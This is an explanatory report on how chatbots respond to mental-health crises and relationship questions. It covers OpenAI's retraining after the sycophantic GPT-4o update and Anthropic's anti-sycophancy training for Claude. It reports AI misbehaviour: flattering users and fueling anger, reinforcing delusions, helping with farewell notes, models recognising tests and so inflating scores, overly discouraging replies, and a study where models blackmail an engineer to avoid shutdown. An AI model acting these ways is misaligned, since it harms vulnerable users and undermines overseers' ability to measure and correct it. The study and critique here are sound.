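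If someone called 988 to complain about a partner, the counselor would ask about suicide within a few minutes. That makes sense on a suicide prevention line, where many callers are at risk. If a chatbot asked everyone with the same complaint, users would soon ignore the question, as they do other repeated notices. It would be better for a general-purpose chatbot to ask when it detects signs of danger, such as hopelessness or a sudden question about pills, and to ask as directly as a counselor would.

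A chatbot company can copy a crisis line's questions more easily than its staff oversight. A 988 counselor who is unsure can consult a supervisor during the call, and staff discuss each emergency dispatch afterward. To provide similar oversight, the company would need clinicians to read a sample of conversations after a referral and judge whether the chatbot had missed a warning or overreacted. This would cost money and reduce users' privacy.

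Samaritans also restricts people who call very often. Someone who makes at least 100 calls or spends at least 20 hours on the line within 30 days has to talk to a support officer about their use of the service, or accept a 30-day restriction. Twenty hours is about 40 minutes a day, which would not be unusual for a companion chatbot user. The charity introduced the limit to keep its lines open for others, and that reason doesn't apply to software. But the support officer also suggests other help and may agree on a plan for continued calls, and this conversation could be a useful model for how chatbots respond to emotional reliance.

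### When help is full or unaffordable

A referral to a crisis line depends on someone answering. *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit, found that 988 counselors answered about 90% of calls in September 2025, with state rates ranging from about 57% to 100%. About 46,000 of roughly 460,000 calls went unanswered that month, although some of those callers may have changed their minds. People who prefer typing, as many chatbot users presumably do, can wait much longer than callers. The average monthly wait ranged from 44 seconds to more than 12 minutes for texts, but never exceeded 39 seconds for calls.

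More referrals would add to the load on 988. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) reports that the service often receives around 700,000 contacts a month and that about three in four call centers are short of staff. More than a million people worldwide talk to ChatGPT about suicide each week. If 100,000 of them contacted 988 each week, its volume would rise by more than half. A company that sends many people to a public service could reasonably help pay for it, or at least warn it before changing when the chatbot displays the service's number.

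Crisis lines are free, but the care they recommend often isn't. KFF expects changes in federal policy to leave more Americans without health insurance, which could make treatment harder to get and send more people back to 988. Advice to "see a therapist" is of little use to someone who has already told the chatbot they can't afford one. A better referral would name a free or low-cost service that is taking new clients, but the chatbot would need current local information. Some services will have closed, like the eating disorder helpline that shut down as NEDA promoted its chatbot, Tessa. A user who has to wait six weeks for an appointment will probably keep talking to the chatbot, so the quality of its answers still matters after the referral.

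## OpenAI's retraining of ChatGPT for distress and emotional reliance

The advice someone gets from ChatGPT while waiting for an appointment depends on how OpenAI has trained it. In October 2025 the company retrained its main model for conversations about severe mental illness, suicide and emotional reliance, without cutting off anyone's access, and published figures showing large improvements. Six months earlier, though, another round of training had made ChatGPT's advice worse.

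### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The cause was how OpenAI scores answers during training. The model first learns to imitate ideal answers written by people or other models. It then writes its own answers, which OpenAI scores on signals such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

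This can happen without anyone intending it. For a hypothetical example, suppose the main signal gives a balanced answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.4, while users' ratings give them 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the balanced answer scores higher, 0.68 to 0.50. If it counts for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.64, and training pushes the model toward flattery.

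Before the release, some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. The company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it went ahead because of the users' reaction. Two days after the release, staff changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

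The update also broke OpenAI's own rules. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, has a section against sycophancy. A written standard evidently does little unless someone tests the model against it before release. OpenAI promised to run such tests and to hold back future models that have problems of this kind. It also acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than they had a year earlier.

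Lawsuits have since alleged that GPT-4o intensified users' delusions and suicidal thinking, according to *DelusionEval* (2026), a study of delusional conversations. In a suit over the death of a US teenager, OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had encouraged the user to seek help, as Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* reported. That encouragement alone doesn't settle whether OpenAI was responsible, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline and still give a harmful reply fifty messages later. OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards work less well in long conversations, according to *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly*.

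### A rule for users that looked like a ban on advice

A new version of OpenAI's *Usage Policies* took effect on October 29, 2025. It forbids using OpenAI's services to provide "tailored advice that requires a license," such as legal or medical advice, unless someone who holds that license is suitably involved. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) reported that the update mostly changed the wording and that ChatGPT still drafted contracts for anyone who asked, although some lawyers had celebrated the update as a ban on legal advice from ChatGPT. The law firm Baker Donelson also told clients that the tools would work as before and that the revisions were essentially an attempt to limit liability.

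The policy sets rules for people who use the service, though the sentence is understandably misread as a limit on what ChatGPT will give advice about. The policy doesn't change the model, so a person who asks whether to stop taking a drug gets the same answer as before. It's also unclear whether this person breaks the rule, because "provision" better describes a business that sells ChatGPT's legal letters to customers without involving a lawyer. If OpenAI enforced the rule against people seeking advice for themselves, it would punish the people the rule might be expected to protect.

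The Illinois act puts the duty on whoever offers the therapy, while OpenAI's policy puts it on the customer. In practice the policy works much like a disclaimer, and few users will read it. Retraining affects every user, whether or not they know the rules. An outsider can tell retraining from a policy change by asking the model the same questions before and after the announcement.

### How OpenAI retrained the model

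OpenAI released the retrained model to users on October 3, 2025, and described the work in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company first wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, each covering a type of sensitive conversation and the good and bad replies to it. The guide to emotional reliance, for example, explains how to tell it from healthy use.

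More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped OpenAI retrain ChatGPT over several months. Some wrote ideal replies, and others rated replies from different models or advised on the approach. OpenAI used the guides to train the model and track its performance. Language models graded most of the tests because clinicians could not read every reply.

OpenAI published examples of the retrained model's replies. In one, a frightened user says that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. ChatGPT acknowledges the fear, says plainly that no aircraft can do this, offers a breathing exercise, and suggests talking to a friend, a doctor or the 988 crisis line. In another, a user prefers talking to AI over real people. ChatGPT replies that it is there to add to what people provide, and that the user deserves connection with others too. It then asks why talking to ChatGPT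 feels easier. A counselor might ask the same question, but it also encourages the user to keep chatting. To reduce reliance, ChatGPT could have asked whom the user might call that evening.

At about the same time, OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks, and began routing conversations to a safer model when they become sensitive. This routing can protect users of an older model without retraining that model, but only if the system recognizes the distress. If a user seems to be planning to harm others, OpenAI sends the conversation to human reviewers, who can ban the account or, if the threat is imminent, involve the police. OpenAI said in 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

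### Three measures with different baselines

OpenAI reported the effect in three ways, and news coverage often ran them together. The table keeps them apart.

| Measure | Compared with | Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated fall in undesired replies in real use | GPT-5 from August 2025 | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies as judged by clinicians | GPT-4o | 39% (677 replies) | 52% (630 replies) | 42% (507 replies) |
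| Replies that met the standard on hard tests, graded by software | GPT-5 from August 2025 | 27%, then 92% | 77%, then 91% | 50%, then 97% |

The first row comes closest to what users experienced, but it also reflects changes other than training. OpenAI credits the fall for self-harm to "additional safeguards and the improved model".

The third row has the most striking numbers and needs the most careful reading. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company built these tests around cases its existing models were handling badly, so the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The 27% score in August therefore doesn't mean that ChatGPT failed nearly three-quarters of users with signs of psychosis. Choosing cases this way also favors the newer model, just as almost any other student would do better on an exam made up of questions one student got wrong.

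On the hard tests, failures fell from 73% to 8% for severe symptoms, a drop of 89%. They fell by 61% for self-harm and 94% for emotional reliance. Clinicians found smaller reductions in failures in all three areas, even though they were comparing the new model with the older GPT-4o. They reviewed different conversations, so the gap has no single explanation. One likely reason is that software graded the hard tests against the same guides OpenAI had used in training, while clinicians could apply their own standards.

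The clinicians' figures probably give the more cautious estimate of the improvement, but they don't include the starting rate of undesired replies. A 39% fall could mean a drop from 50% to about 30%, or from 10% to about 6%.

### What the figures support

The figures are good evidence that the new model follows OpenAI's guides much better than the August version did. It is less clear whether following the guides helps people, partly because experts disagree about what a good reply is. Clinicians who rated the same reply agreed 71% to 77% of the time.

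The 74% agreement is weaker than it sounds because two raters often agree by chance. If each marks half of all replies as undesirable at random, they will agree about 50% of the time, so 74% is about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. If each marks only a fifth, they will agree about 68% of the time by chance, and 74% is barely better. Professionals who graded advice for harm in the UK trial by Luettgau and colleagues also agreed only weakly. An automated score of 92% compliance therefore measures how often a model follows OpenAI's answers to questions on which clinicians still disagree.

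The estimates from real use are also limited because the relevant conversations are rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and that 0.15% show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. To find most of these people, the company has to accept many false alarms. Suppose 15 of every 10,000 users are in danger, and a detector catches 12 of them but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others (both detection rates are invented). It would flag about 22 people, 10 of them by mistake. The three it missed would not appear in the statistics, and they might be the people whose distress ChatGPT had also failed to detect.

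OpenAI's estimated percentages, though small, implied that about 560,000 of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania each week and 1.2 million showed signs of emotional dependence, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. If ChatGPT mishandled conversations with even 1% of the second group, 12,000 people a week would be affected.

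All three measures describe ChatGPT's replies, so they can't show whether anyone called a friend, slept better or survived a crisis as a result. OpenAI could learn more by releasing such an update in stages and asking consenting users a few weeks later how they were and whom they had talked to. This survey would have the same weaknesses as the surveys of crisis line callers, but it would at least measure how users fared.

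### What independent tests found

Outside tests support the claim that newer models are safer when a crisis is obvious. Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behavior, published the largest of them in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users in crisis and 77 model versions from eight developers. Software graded the replies for 14 behaviors that Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

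The newest models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. They reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o and other older models. Transluce could reach the older models only through the developer API, so they may have behaved differently in the apps people used. Models from several companies improved, so OpenAI's method cannot be the only one that works.

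Models did worse when a user in distress asked for help with a task. They wrote fiction about suicide even when details suggested the story was about the user, and occasionally helped with farewell notes. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that models aren't good at detecting this and "they'll still help with the task." Most people who ask for a sad story only want a story, so a model that refused all such requests would fail many users for each one it protected.

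Recognizing distress doesn't guarantee a good response either. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported on research that found chatbots good at spotting distress but often poor at referring users to help. In the simulations by Liao and colleagues, GPT-5.5 asked a teenage girl about suicidal intent in its first reply, as a 988 counselor would. But its rate of high-intensity harm in those tests was 10% to 23%, compared with 8% to 12% for Claude.

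Progress has been uneven from one version to the next. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) compared how often three of OpenAI's models and Ash, a chatbot built for mental health, gave harmful responses.

| Topic | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Ash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and suicide | 12% | 44% | 29% | 0.4% |
| Eating disorders | 18% | 58% | 54% | 8.4% |
| Substance abuse | 31% | 54% | 45% | 9.9% |

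The lead researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, so the last column deserves some suspicion. Their interest in Ash doesn't obviously explain why GPT-5.1 did so much worse than GPT-5, since both compete with Ash. OpenAI said that GPT-5.2 gave fewer undesirable responses than earlier versions. In the researchers' test, it gave fewer than GPT-5.1 but more than GPT-5. Different tests can rank the same models differently, and a company that writes its own test will tend to improve on it.

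Outsiders also struggle to know which model they are testing. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, 2026) tested how chatbots respond to delusional and conspiratorial ideas, both in the ChatGPT app and through the developer interface. They found that GPT-5's behavior in the developer interface reversed completely between August and October. By the time a six-month audit is published, the model it describes may no longer exist.

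### Risk that emerges over time

Many tests judge a model on a single reply. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of chatbot users with suicidal thoughts and other mental health concerns, warns that such tests can miss harm that builds up over a conversation. The problem is most serious for delusions, where each agreeable reply gives the user a reason to go further. To test for this realistically, *DelusionEval* uses transcripts from 18 people who said they had experienced delusional spirals with chatbots.

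Early signs of a crisis are also harder for models to handle than an open emergency. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) ran 2,160 crisis scenarios with four models, and GPT-5 did best. Judges rated 76% of its replies as improving the situation in the first stage of a crisis and 93% in the fourth. If a model responds only when danger is unmistakable, its help comes after the period when talking to a friend might still have been enough.

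In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations. In May 2026 it announced that further training had raised safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm by 50%. A rate can't rise by 50% unless it starts at 67% or below, so the May tests must have been considerably harder. The two figures are compatible, but the October estimate gives a poor idea of how much work remained.

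The May update also introduced temporary notes that let ChatGPT connect warning signs from separate conversations. In OpenAI's tests, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors about the user. The system covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not emotional reliance, which builds up across conversations more than the other three do.

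OpenAI's recent system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, mostly describe further gains. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra performed as well as or better than its predecessor on every safety evaluation and was less likely to refuse harmless requests. The lower refusal rate matters because a model could score perfectly on safety by refusing to discuss anything sad. OpenAI also trained Astra to avoid romantic role-play with users known or predicted to be under 18, and not to present itself to them as a substitute for real relationships. Unlike Character.AI's ban, this keeps open-ended chat available to teenagers, but it depends on guessing ages correctly.

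The main voice model OpenAI released in July 2026 did slightly worse on emotional reliance than the model it replaced, scoring 0.82 compared with 0.88, while its self-harm score improved from 0.89 to 0.96. Both scores are for hard cases. The drop shows that the gains of October 2025 do not carry over automatically to new models, and that a company has to test each one for reliance separately. OpenAI changes its tests over time and warns against comparing scores across system cards, which makes a long-term trend hard to establish.

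A newer problem with all such tests is that models may recognize them. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) pointed out that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of recognizing when it is being tested than GPT-6 Astra had. If a model behaves more carefully when it suspects a test, its scores will overstate how well it treats real users. Anonymized real conversations would be better evidence, but few people outside the companies can see them.

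Most of this work concerns emergencies. In *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that this focus has left a gap and presents a public test, developed with more than 80 licensed experts, that also covers everyday stress and difficult relationships. The woman asking about her boyfriend would have fallen outside all three areas that OpenAI measured in October 2025.

### When users prefer the old behavior

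Retraining keeps a service available, but some users may not want the retrained version. People who tried the sycophantic update before its release liked it, and when Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose among unlabeled chatbots, more than half picked the sycophantic one. Do and colleagues noted in their study of companion disruptions that users also grieved when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

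Routing could make this reaction stronger, because the model changes at the moment the user is upset. Someone who has confided in one model for months might feel rejected by the sudden change of tone and learn to hide distress to avoid it, or might move to a companion app with weaker safeguards. Either response would improve OpenAI's figures by reducing the number of troubling conversations the company sees.

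Public data cannot show how often this happens. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from about 800 million in October 2025 to more than a billion in September 2026, so users did not leave the retrained model en masse. But the people most likely to leave are the emotionally attached ones, and OpenAI estimated that they made up about 0.15% of users, few enough that all of them could have left without visibly lowering the total.

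Users seem not to notice some safety changes. In OpenAI's May 2026 tests, people had no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without the safety notes, which is a reason to aim changes at dangerous situations where possible. Reducing emotional reliance is harder to do unnoticed, because many users come partly for the warmth that encourages it. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to keep users attached. The Decoder reported that a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT.

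### Who can check the training, or require it

Only OpenAI has the real conversations needed to measure the 65% to 80% fall. Transluce came closer than most outsiders because OpenAI and Anthropic gave it anonymized information about how people talk to their chatbots about mental health. Those two companies and Google DeepMind also let it study how their apps differ from the developer versions. Transluce published its transcripts and a template of the agreements it had signed. But its access depended on the companies' consent, and a company that expects bad results can decline.

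No US regulator seems to have ordered this kind of retraining. The FDA has never reviewed ChatGPT, and the Illinois act probably doesn't apply to it. California's Adam's Law will come closest to requiring such retraining, with its limits on flattery and emotional reliance, but those limits protect only children.

If the eight states suing OpenAI under consumer protection laws reach a settlement, it could go further and require particular tests before each release, or access for an independent auditor. The Model Spec might help the states' case, since OpenAI published it and then released a model whose behavior contradicted it. But in the Model Spec OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave and doesn't promise that they will, so a deception claim based on that document alone would be hard to win.

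An order to retrain would also have to define success. If a court adopted OpenAI's own tests, the company could pass by training its models to do well on those particular tests. A better order would have an outside auditor write the test cases, keep them secret until the model is finished, and repeat the test after every significant update. The April 2025 update reached users in two days, so the auditor would need access to new versions before release.

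## Anthropic's training against sycophancy in relationship advice

OpenAI's October 2025 retraining dealt with emergencies, whereas Anthropic has trained Claude on relationship problems that aren't emergencies, like that of the woman asking whether to leave her boyfriend. In April 2026, Anthropic published a study of how often Claude told people what they wanted to hear when they asked for guidance. It had already used the findings to train its new models Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview.

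### How often Claude was sycophantic

Anthropic started with a random sample of 1 million conversations from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000. Anthropic then used a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, to identify about 38,000 requests for personal guidance. More than three-quarters of these concerned health, work, relationships or money.

Another classifier checked for sycophancy, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly.

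| Guidance conversations | Share with sycophancy |
|---|---|
| All topics | 9% |
| Relationships | 25% |
| Spirituality | 38% |
| User pushed back | 18% |
| User did not push back | 9% |

Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations but about 1,100 of the roughly 3,400 sycophantic ones. The rate of sycophancy was higher for spirituality, but fewer people asked about it, and Anthropic concentrated on relationships. Claude often agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. It also helped some users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they had asked it to.

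Anthropic thinks pushback is part of the reason Claude is more sycophantic about relationships. Users objected to what Claude told them in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas, and Claude was more often sycophantic when they did. But more frequent pushback by itself explains very little of the gap in sycophancy between relationships and other topics, which is about 18 percentage points. If pushback raises the rate of sycophancy from 9% to 18% whatever the topic, six more such conversations in every hundred would add only about half a point. Either Claude gives in to pushback much more easily when the topic is relationships, or the user's one-sided account causes most of the sycophancy before the user objects to anything.

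The comparison also somewhat exaggerates the effect of pushback, because one of the classifier's criteria is whether Claude kept its position when challenged, and Claude can fail that criterion only in conversations where someone pushes back.

### How the training works

Anthropic first identified the ways people push back in conversations that end in sycophancy. For example, some criticize Claude's first assessment, and others supply a lot of one-sided detail. The company then used these patterns to build synthetic relationship scenarios.

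For each scenario, the model being trained writes two answers. A separate copy of Claude grades how well they follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. As in OpenAI's training, a good score makes similar answers more likely.

An invented scenario shows what the grader has to judge. The woman has described the missed birthday dinner, and Claude has said it can't tell from her account whether her boyfriend lied or forgot. She replies that Claude is taking his side. She adds that he also forgot their anniversary, he is always on his phone, and her sister has never trusted him.

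In a sycophantic answer, Claude apologizes, says the pattern is now clear, and tells her that he is gaslighting her. Claude treats her further complaints and anger as evidence, though neither helps establish whether he promised to come to the dinner.

In a better answer, Claude says that she has good reason to be upset about three letdowns in a year, whether he lied or forgot. Claude explains that the new details suggest carelessness but don't show that he is trying to make her doubt her memory. It asks whether they exchanged any messages about the dinner, and whether she would want to stay if he had simply forgotten. The last question may help her most, because she can answer it without knowing what he was thinking.

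Claude could also avoid sycophancy by repeating that it has heard only one side and suggesting that she is overreacting. A grader that checked only whether Claude gave in would score this answer well, because Claude keeps its original position. But the answer is unkind, and it judges her on as little evidence as the sycophantic answer used to judge him. Anthropic's constitution also calls for honesty and respect for users' autonomy, so the grader has grounds to mark it down.

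The grader must also recognize when Claude should change its mind. If the woman finds a message in which her boyfriend agreed to come, his denial was false, and Claude should say so. If she mentions that he shoved her, her safety matters more than the dinner. Even people find it hard to tell a new fact from a more forceful version of the old complaint. A grader that is also a Claude model may make the same mistakes as the model it grades.

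### The stress test

Anthropic tested the new models on real conversations, shared by users through the feedback button, in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. The new model received part of a conversation as if it had written the earlier replies itself, a technique called prefilling, and then wrote the next reply. Avoiding sycophancy is harder here than in a new conversation because Claude tries to stay consistent with its earlier replies. In the woman's case, the new model would have to withdraw a verdict on the boyfriend that it appeared to have just given.

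Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, when giving relationship guidance. It was also sycophantic less often in personal guidance overall, although the training scenarios were all about relationships. Mythos Preview improved as well.

Anthropic's examples suggest the new models made better use of what users had already told them. One person asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said the texts weren't clingy but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. Another person wanted praise for their writing and then an estimate of their intelligence based on it. Sonnet 4.6 flattered them, while Mythos Preview said it didn't have enough information to judge.

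Anthropic measured the halving on conversations it chose because earlier models had handled them badly, and the tests start from a point that most users never reach. The result therefore doesn't mean that sycophancy in ordinary relationship conversations fell from 25% to about 12%. If some of the bad replies came from Opus 4.6, the choice of conversations may also favor Opus 4.7, as OpenAI's hard tests favored its newer model. Repeating the original survey with conversations from Opus 4.7 would give a rate for ordinary use.

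Anthropic also acknowledges it can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because many other things change between models. To find out, it would have to train two copies of the same model, one with the relationship scenarios and one without, and give both the stress test.

The measurements also depend on automated graders. Anthropic's staff checked a small number of the grades by hand, using only conversations that users had agreed to share. Even careful human graders may disagree about where sympathy becomes sycophancy.

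The sample covers only Claude's users, who don't represent the general population and must be at least 18 under Anthropic's rules. The transcripts also don't show what people did afterward. A woman who received a balanced answer may have talked to her boyfriend, or she may have asked other chatbots until one agreed with her.

### Does the training carry over to other situations?

Anthropic can't write a scenario for every quarrel, so the training is useful only if Claude applies it to new ones. Other tests of Opus 4.7 are less encouraging than the stress test. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), a news report on the company's own safety tests, covers an automated audit in which one model tests another through simulated conversations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, reports results on MASK, a set of prompts that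 test whether a model will contradict its stated belief under pressure.

| Test | What it covers | Result for Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Stress test | Real relationship conversations that had gone wrong | Half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 |
| Automated audit | Simulated conversations on many subjects | Sycophancy score very similar to earlier models' |
| MASK | Contradicting a stated belief under pressure | 9.8%, the same as Opus 4.6 |

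Anthropic's expert testers also found Opus 4.7 prone to "sycophantic agreement under pushback," which is the habit the relationship training was meant to correct.

These results are compatible. In the Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic defines sycophancy in the audit as unprompted praise or validation of bad ideas, so the audit might miss a model that gives way only when a user objects. MASK does apply pressure, but it tests whether a model stands by its beliefs, which is different from being fair to a boyfriend who isn't in the conversation. The simplest explanation is that Claude became better at giving personal guidance but not much better at resisting pressure in general.

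Later models don't show a steady trend. Mythos Preview contradicted its own beliefs on 4.4% of the MASK prompts, but the newer Mythos 5 did so on 8.6%. Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate, at 3.1%, compared with 13.3% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described results on user well-being as broadly comparable to those of the previous Opus model.

Experiments on a different kind of misbehavior help explain when training carries over. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests using fictional dilemmas in which a model working on its own can, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the test, all showing a model resisting the temptation, reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the model reasoning about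 its values, misbehavior fell to about 3%.

Kutasov and colleagues then tried examples in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives thoughtful advice. This dataset had far less text and looked much less like the test, since the model had no decision of its own to make. But it worked as well as the largest set of examples that resembled the test, and the model trained on it did better on a broader audit. Before training, Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, misbehavior was 19%. The researchers conclude that a model learns more from the reasons for good behavior than from demonstrations alone.

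Anthropic's relationship training partly resembles both approaches. The scenarios copy the kinds of pushback that lead to sycophancy in real conversations, and the stress test used conversations of the same kind. Some of the improvement could therefore be as narrow as the drop from 22% to 15%. But the grader applied general principles, and the gains extended to topics that the scenarios didn't cover. Those topics were still personal guidance, so this is evidence only that the gains carry over between similar kinds of advice.

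A model's earlier training may also affect what it learns from such examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a specification of how the models should behave, before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could then adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents described. An example in which Claude declines to call the boyfriend a gaslighter might likewise teach one model to be fair to people who aren't present, and another to avoid giving opinions.

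OpenAI had less success with a similar method. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that a model trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored about the same on realistic chat and agent tests as one trained on documents about badly behaved AI. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of their documents survived later training. The two companies used different models and documents, so the results don't contradict each other, but the method may work at one company and fail at another.

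Lindsey (2026), who studies the internal workings of Anthropic's models, wrote in December in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often fails to carry over well to new situations, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect only a narrow range of situations. This is a judgment about alignment training as a whole, not a test of relationship advice. It fits the mixed results for Opus 4.7 better than the stress test alone would suggest.

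Another approach is to have AI search for better training methods. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, propose methods and data, and train a smaller model for about 30 minutes at a time. Claude worked on ten alignment failures, one at a time. The best methods reduced each failure and worked on a test the system hadn't trained for, in simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

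This could make it much easier to fix sycophancy that a benchmark can measure. Chen and colleagues also checked that the models largely kept their general capabilities, but a model can stay good at mathematics while becoming unpleasant to confide in. This kind of search will protect a quality such as warmth only if someone tests for it.

### When a model becomes too cold or too contrary

Anthropic had tested for this problem before the April study. In a December 2025 post on protecting users' well-being, it described a stress test that used a broad set of older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected course 37% of the time, compared with 16.5% for Sonnet 4.5 and 10% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic hadn't selected the conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed no correction, and the figures aren't comparable with those for Opus 4.7.

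Anthropic attributed the differences to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which testers sometimes found excessive. It then reduced this pushback in Opus 4.5, which probably explains that model's low score. Yet in simulated conversations, all three models scored 70–85% lower on sycophancy than an earlier model, Opus 4.1. A company that published only the simulated results could have presented Opus 4.5 as a clear success.

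Opus 4.5 did far better in a similar test where the danger was obvious, responding appropriately 91% of the time in conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles. A model may be more likely to change direction when a user is at risk than when it has only agreed too readily with a user about a boyfriend, though the two sets of conversations also differ in other ways.

The same trade-off seems to have appeared again in Sonnet 5, released in June 2026. It was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic's audit found slightly more "wet blanket" replies, the company's term for replies with an excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing tone. Anthropic considers the two changes "potentially linked." Staff who tried the model noticed a cooler, more reserved tone in personal conversations, and the audit found no improvement in warmth.

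The increase was small, and Anthropic's evidence doesn't show that one change caused the other. It does show why a sycophancy rate is a poor target by itself. Suppose 100 people each describe a quarrel, and 60 of them judged it fairly while 40 are mostly in the wrong. Two hypothetical models respond as follows.

| | Warmer model | Stricter model |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with people who are right | 54 of 60 | 36 of 60 |
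| Agrees with people who are wrong | 10 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Sycophancy rate | 25% | 10% |
| Needless disagreement | 10% | 40% |
| Sound responses overall | 84 | 72 |

The stricter model scores better on sycophancy but gives worse advice overall. It tells 24 people who are right that they aren't, and one of them may be a woman whose partner really is lying to her. On the Reddit posts that Cheng and colleagues used, a model that always disagreed with the writer would get a perfect score.

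A better test would use pairs of conversations that differ in one fact. In one version, the woman has a message in which her boyfriend agreed to come to dinner, and in the other she has only her memory. In both versions, a sycophantic model would condemn him and a contrary one would defend him. A good model would assess the two versions differently, and a grader could check this without deciding what the ideal reply is. Testers could also vary only the user's tone, since an angry message and a calm one with the same facts should lead to the same assessment.

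Like GPT-6.2 Astra, Sonnet 5 may also recognize a simulated test. In about 6% of the audit transcripts, it wrote that it might be in one. The April stress test is less exposed to this risk because it starts from real conversations.

Many users prefer sycophantic answers, so a colder Claude could also drive some of them to a companion app that takes their side. Their departure would make Claude's sycophancy rate look better, as it would OpenAI's figures. Anthropic's study did not measure whether users left in this way.

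The conflict between warmth and honesty probably depends largely on how the model expresses its doubts. In the invented scenario, the better answer takes the woman's disappointment seriously before it questions her conclusion. Training can reward both parts of that answer if the grader checks for both.

### People who have nobody else to ask

Some users told Claude that they turned to AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. Anthropic found many high-stakes questions, on topics including immigration, infant care, medication doses and credit card debt. Claude acknowledges its limits in these areas and recommends human help, which is sensible advice for people who can get that help.

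Claude has a better referral system for crises than for other problems. When a classifier detects a possible risk of suicide or self-harm, a banner directs the user to services from a network that covers more than 170 countries. A user with a visa problem, for example, gets only Claude's written response.

The study gives only a rough idea of how many people lack other support. About 22% mentioned seeking help elsewhere, from family, friends, professionals or digital sources. Some of the other 78% may have had support too, since a woman asking about her boyfriend has no particular reason to mention that she has already called her sister. The 22% also includes people who had only searched online, so it doesn't show how many had a person to turn to.

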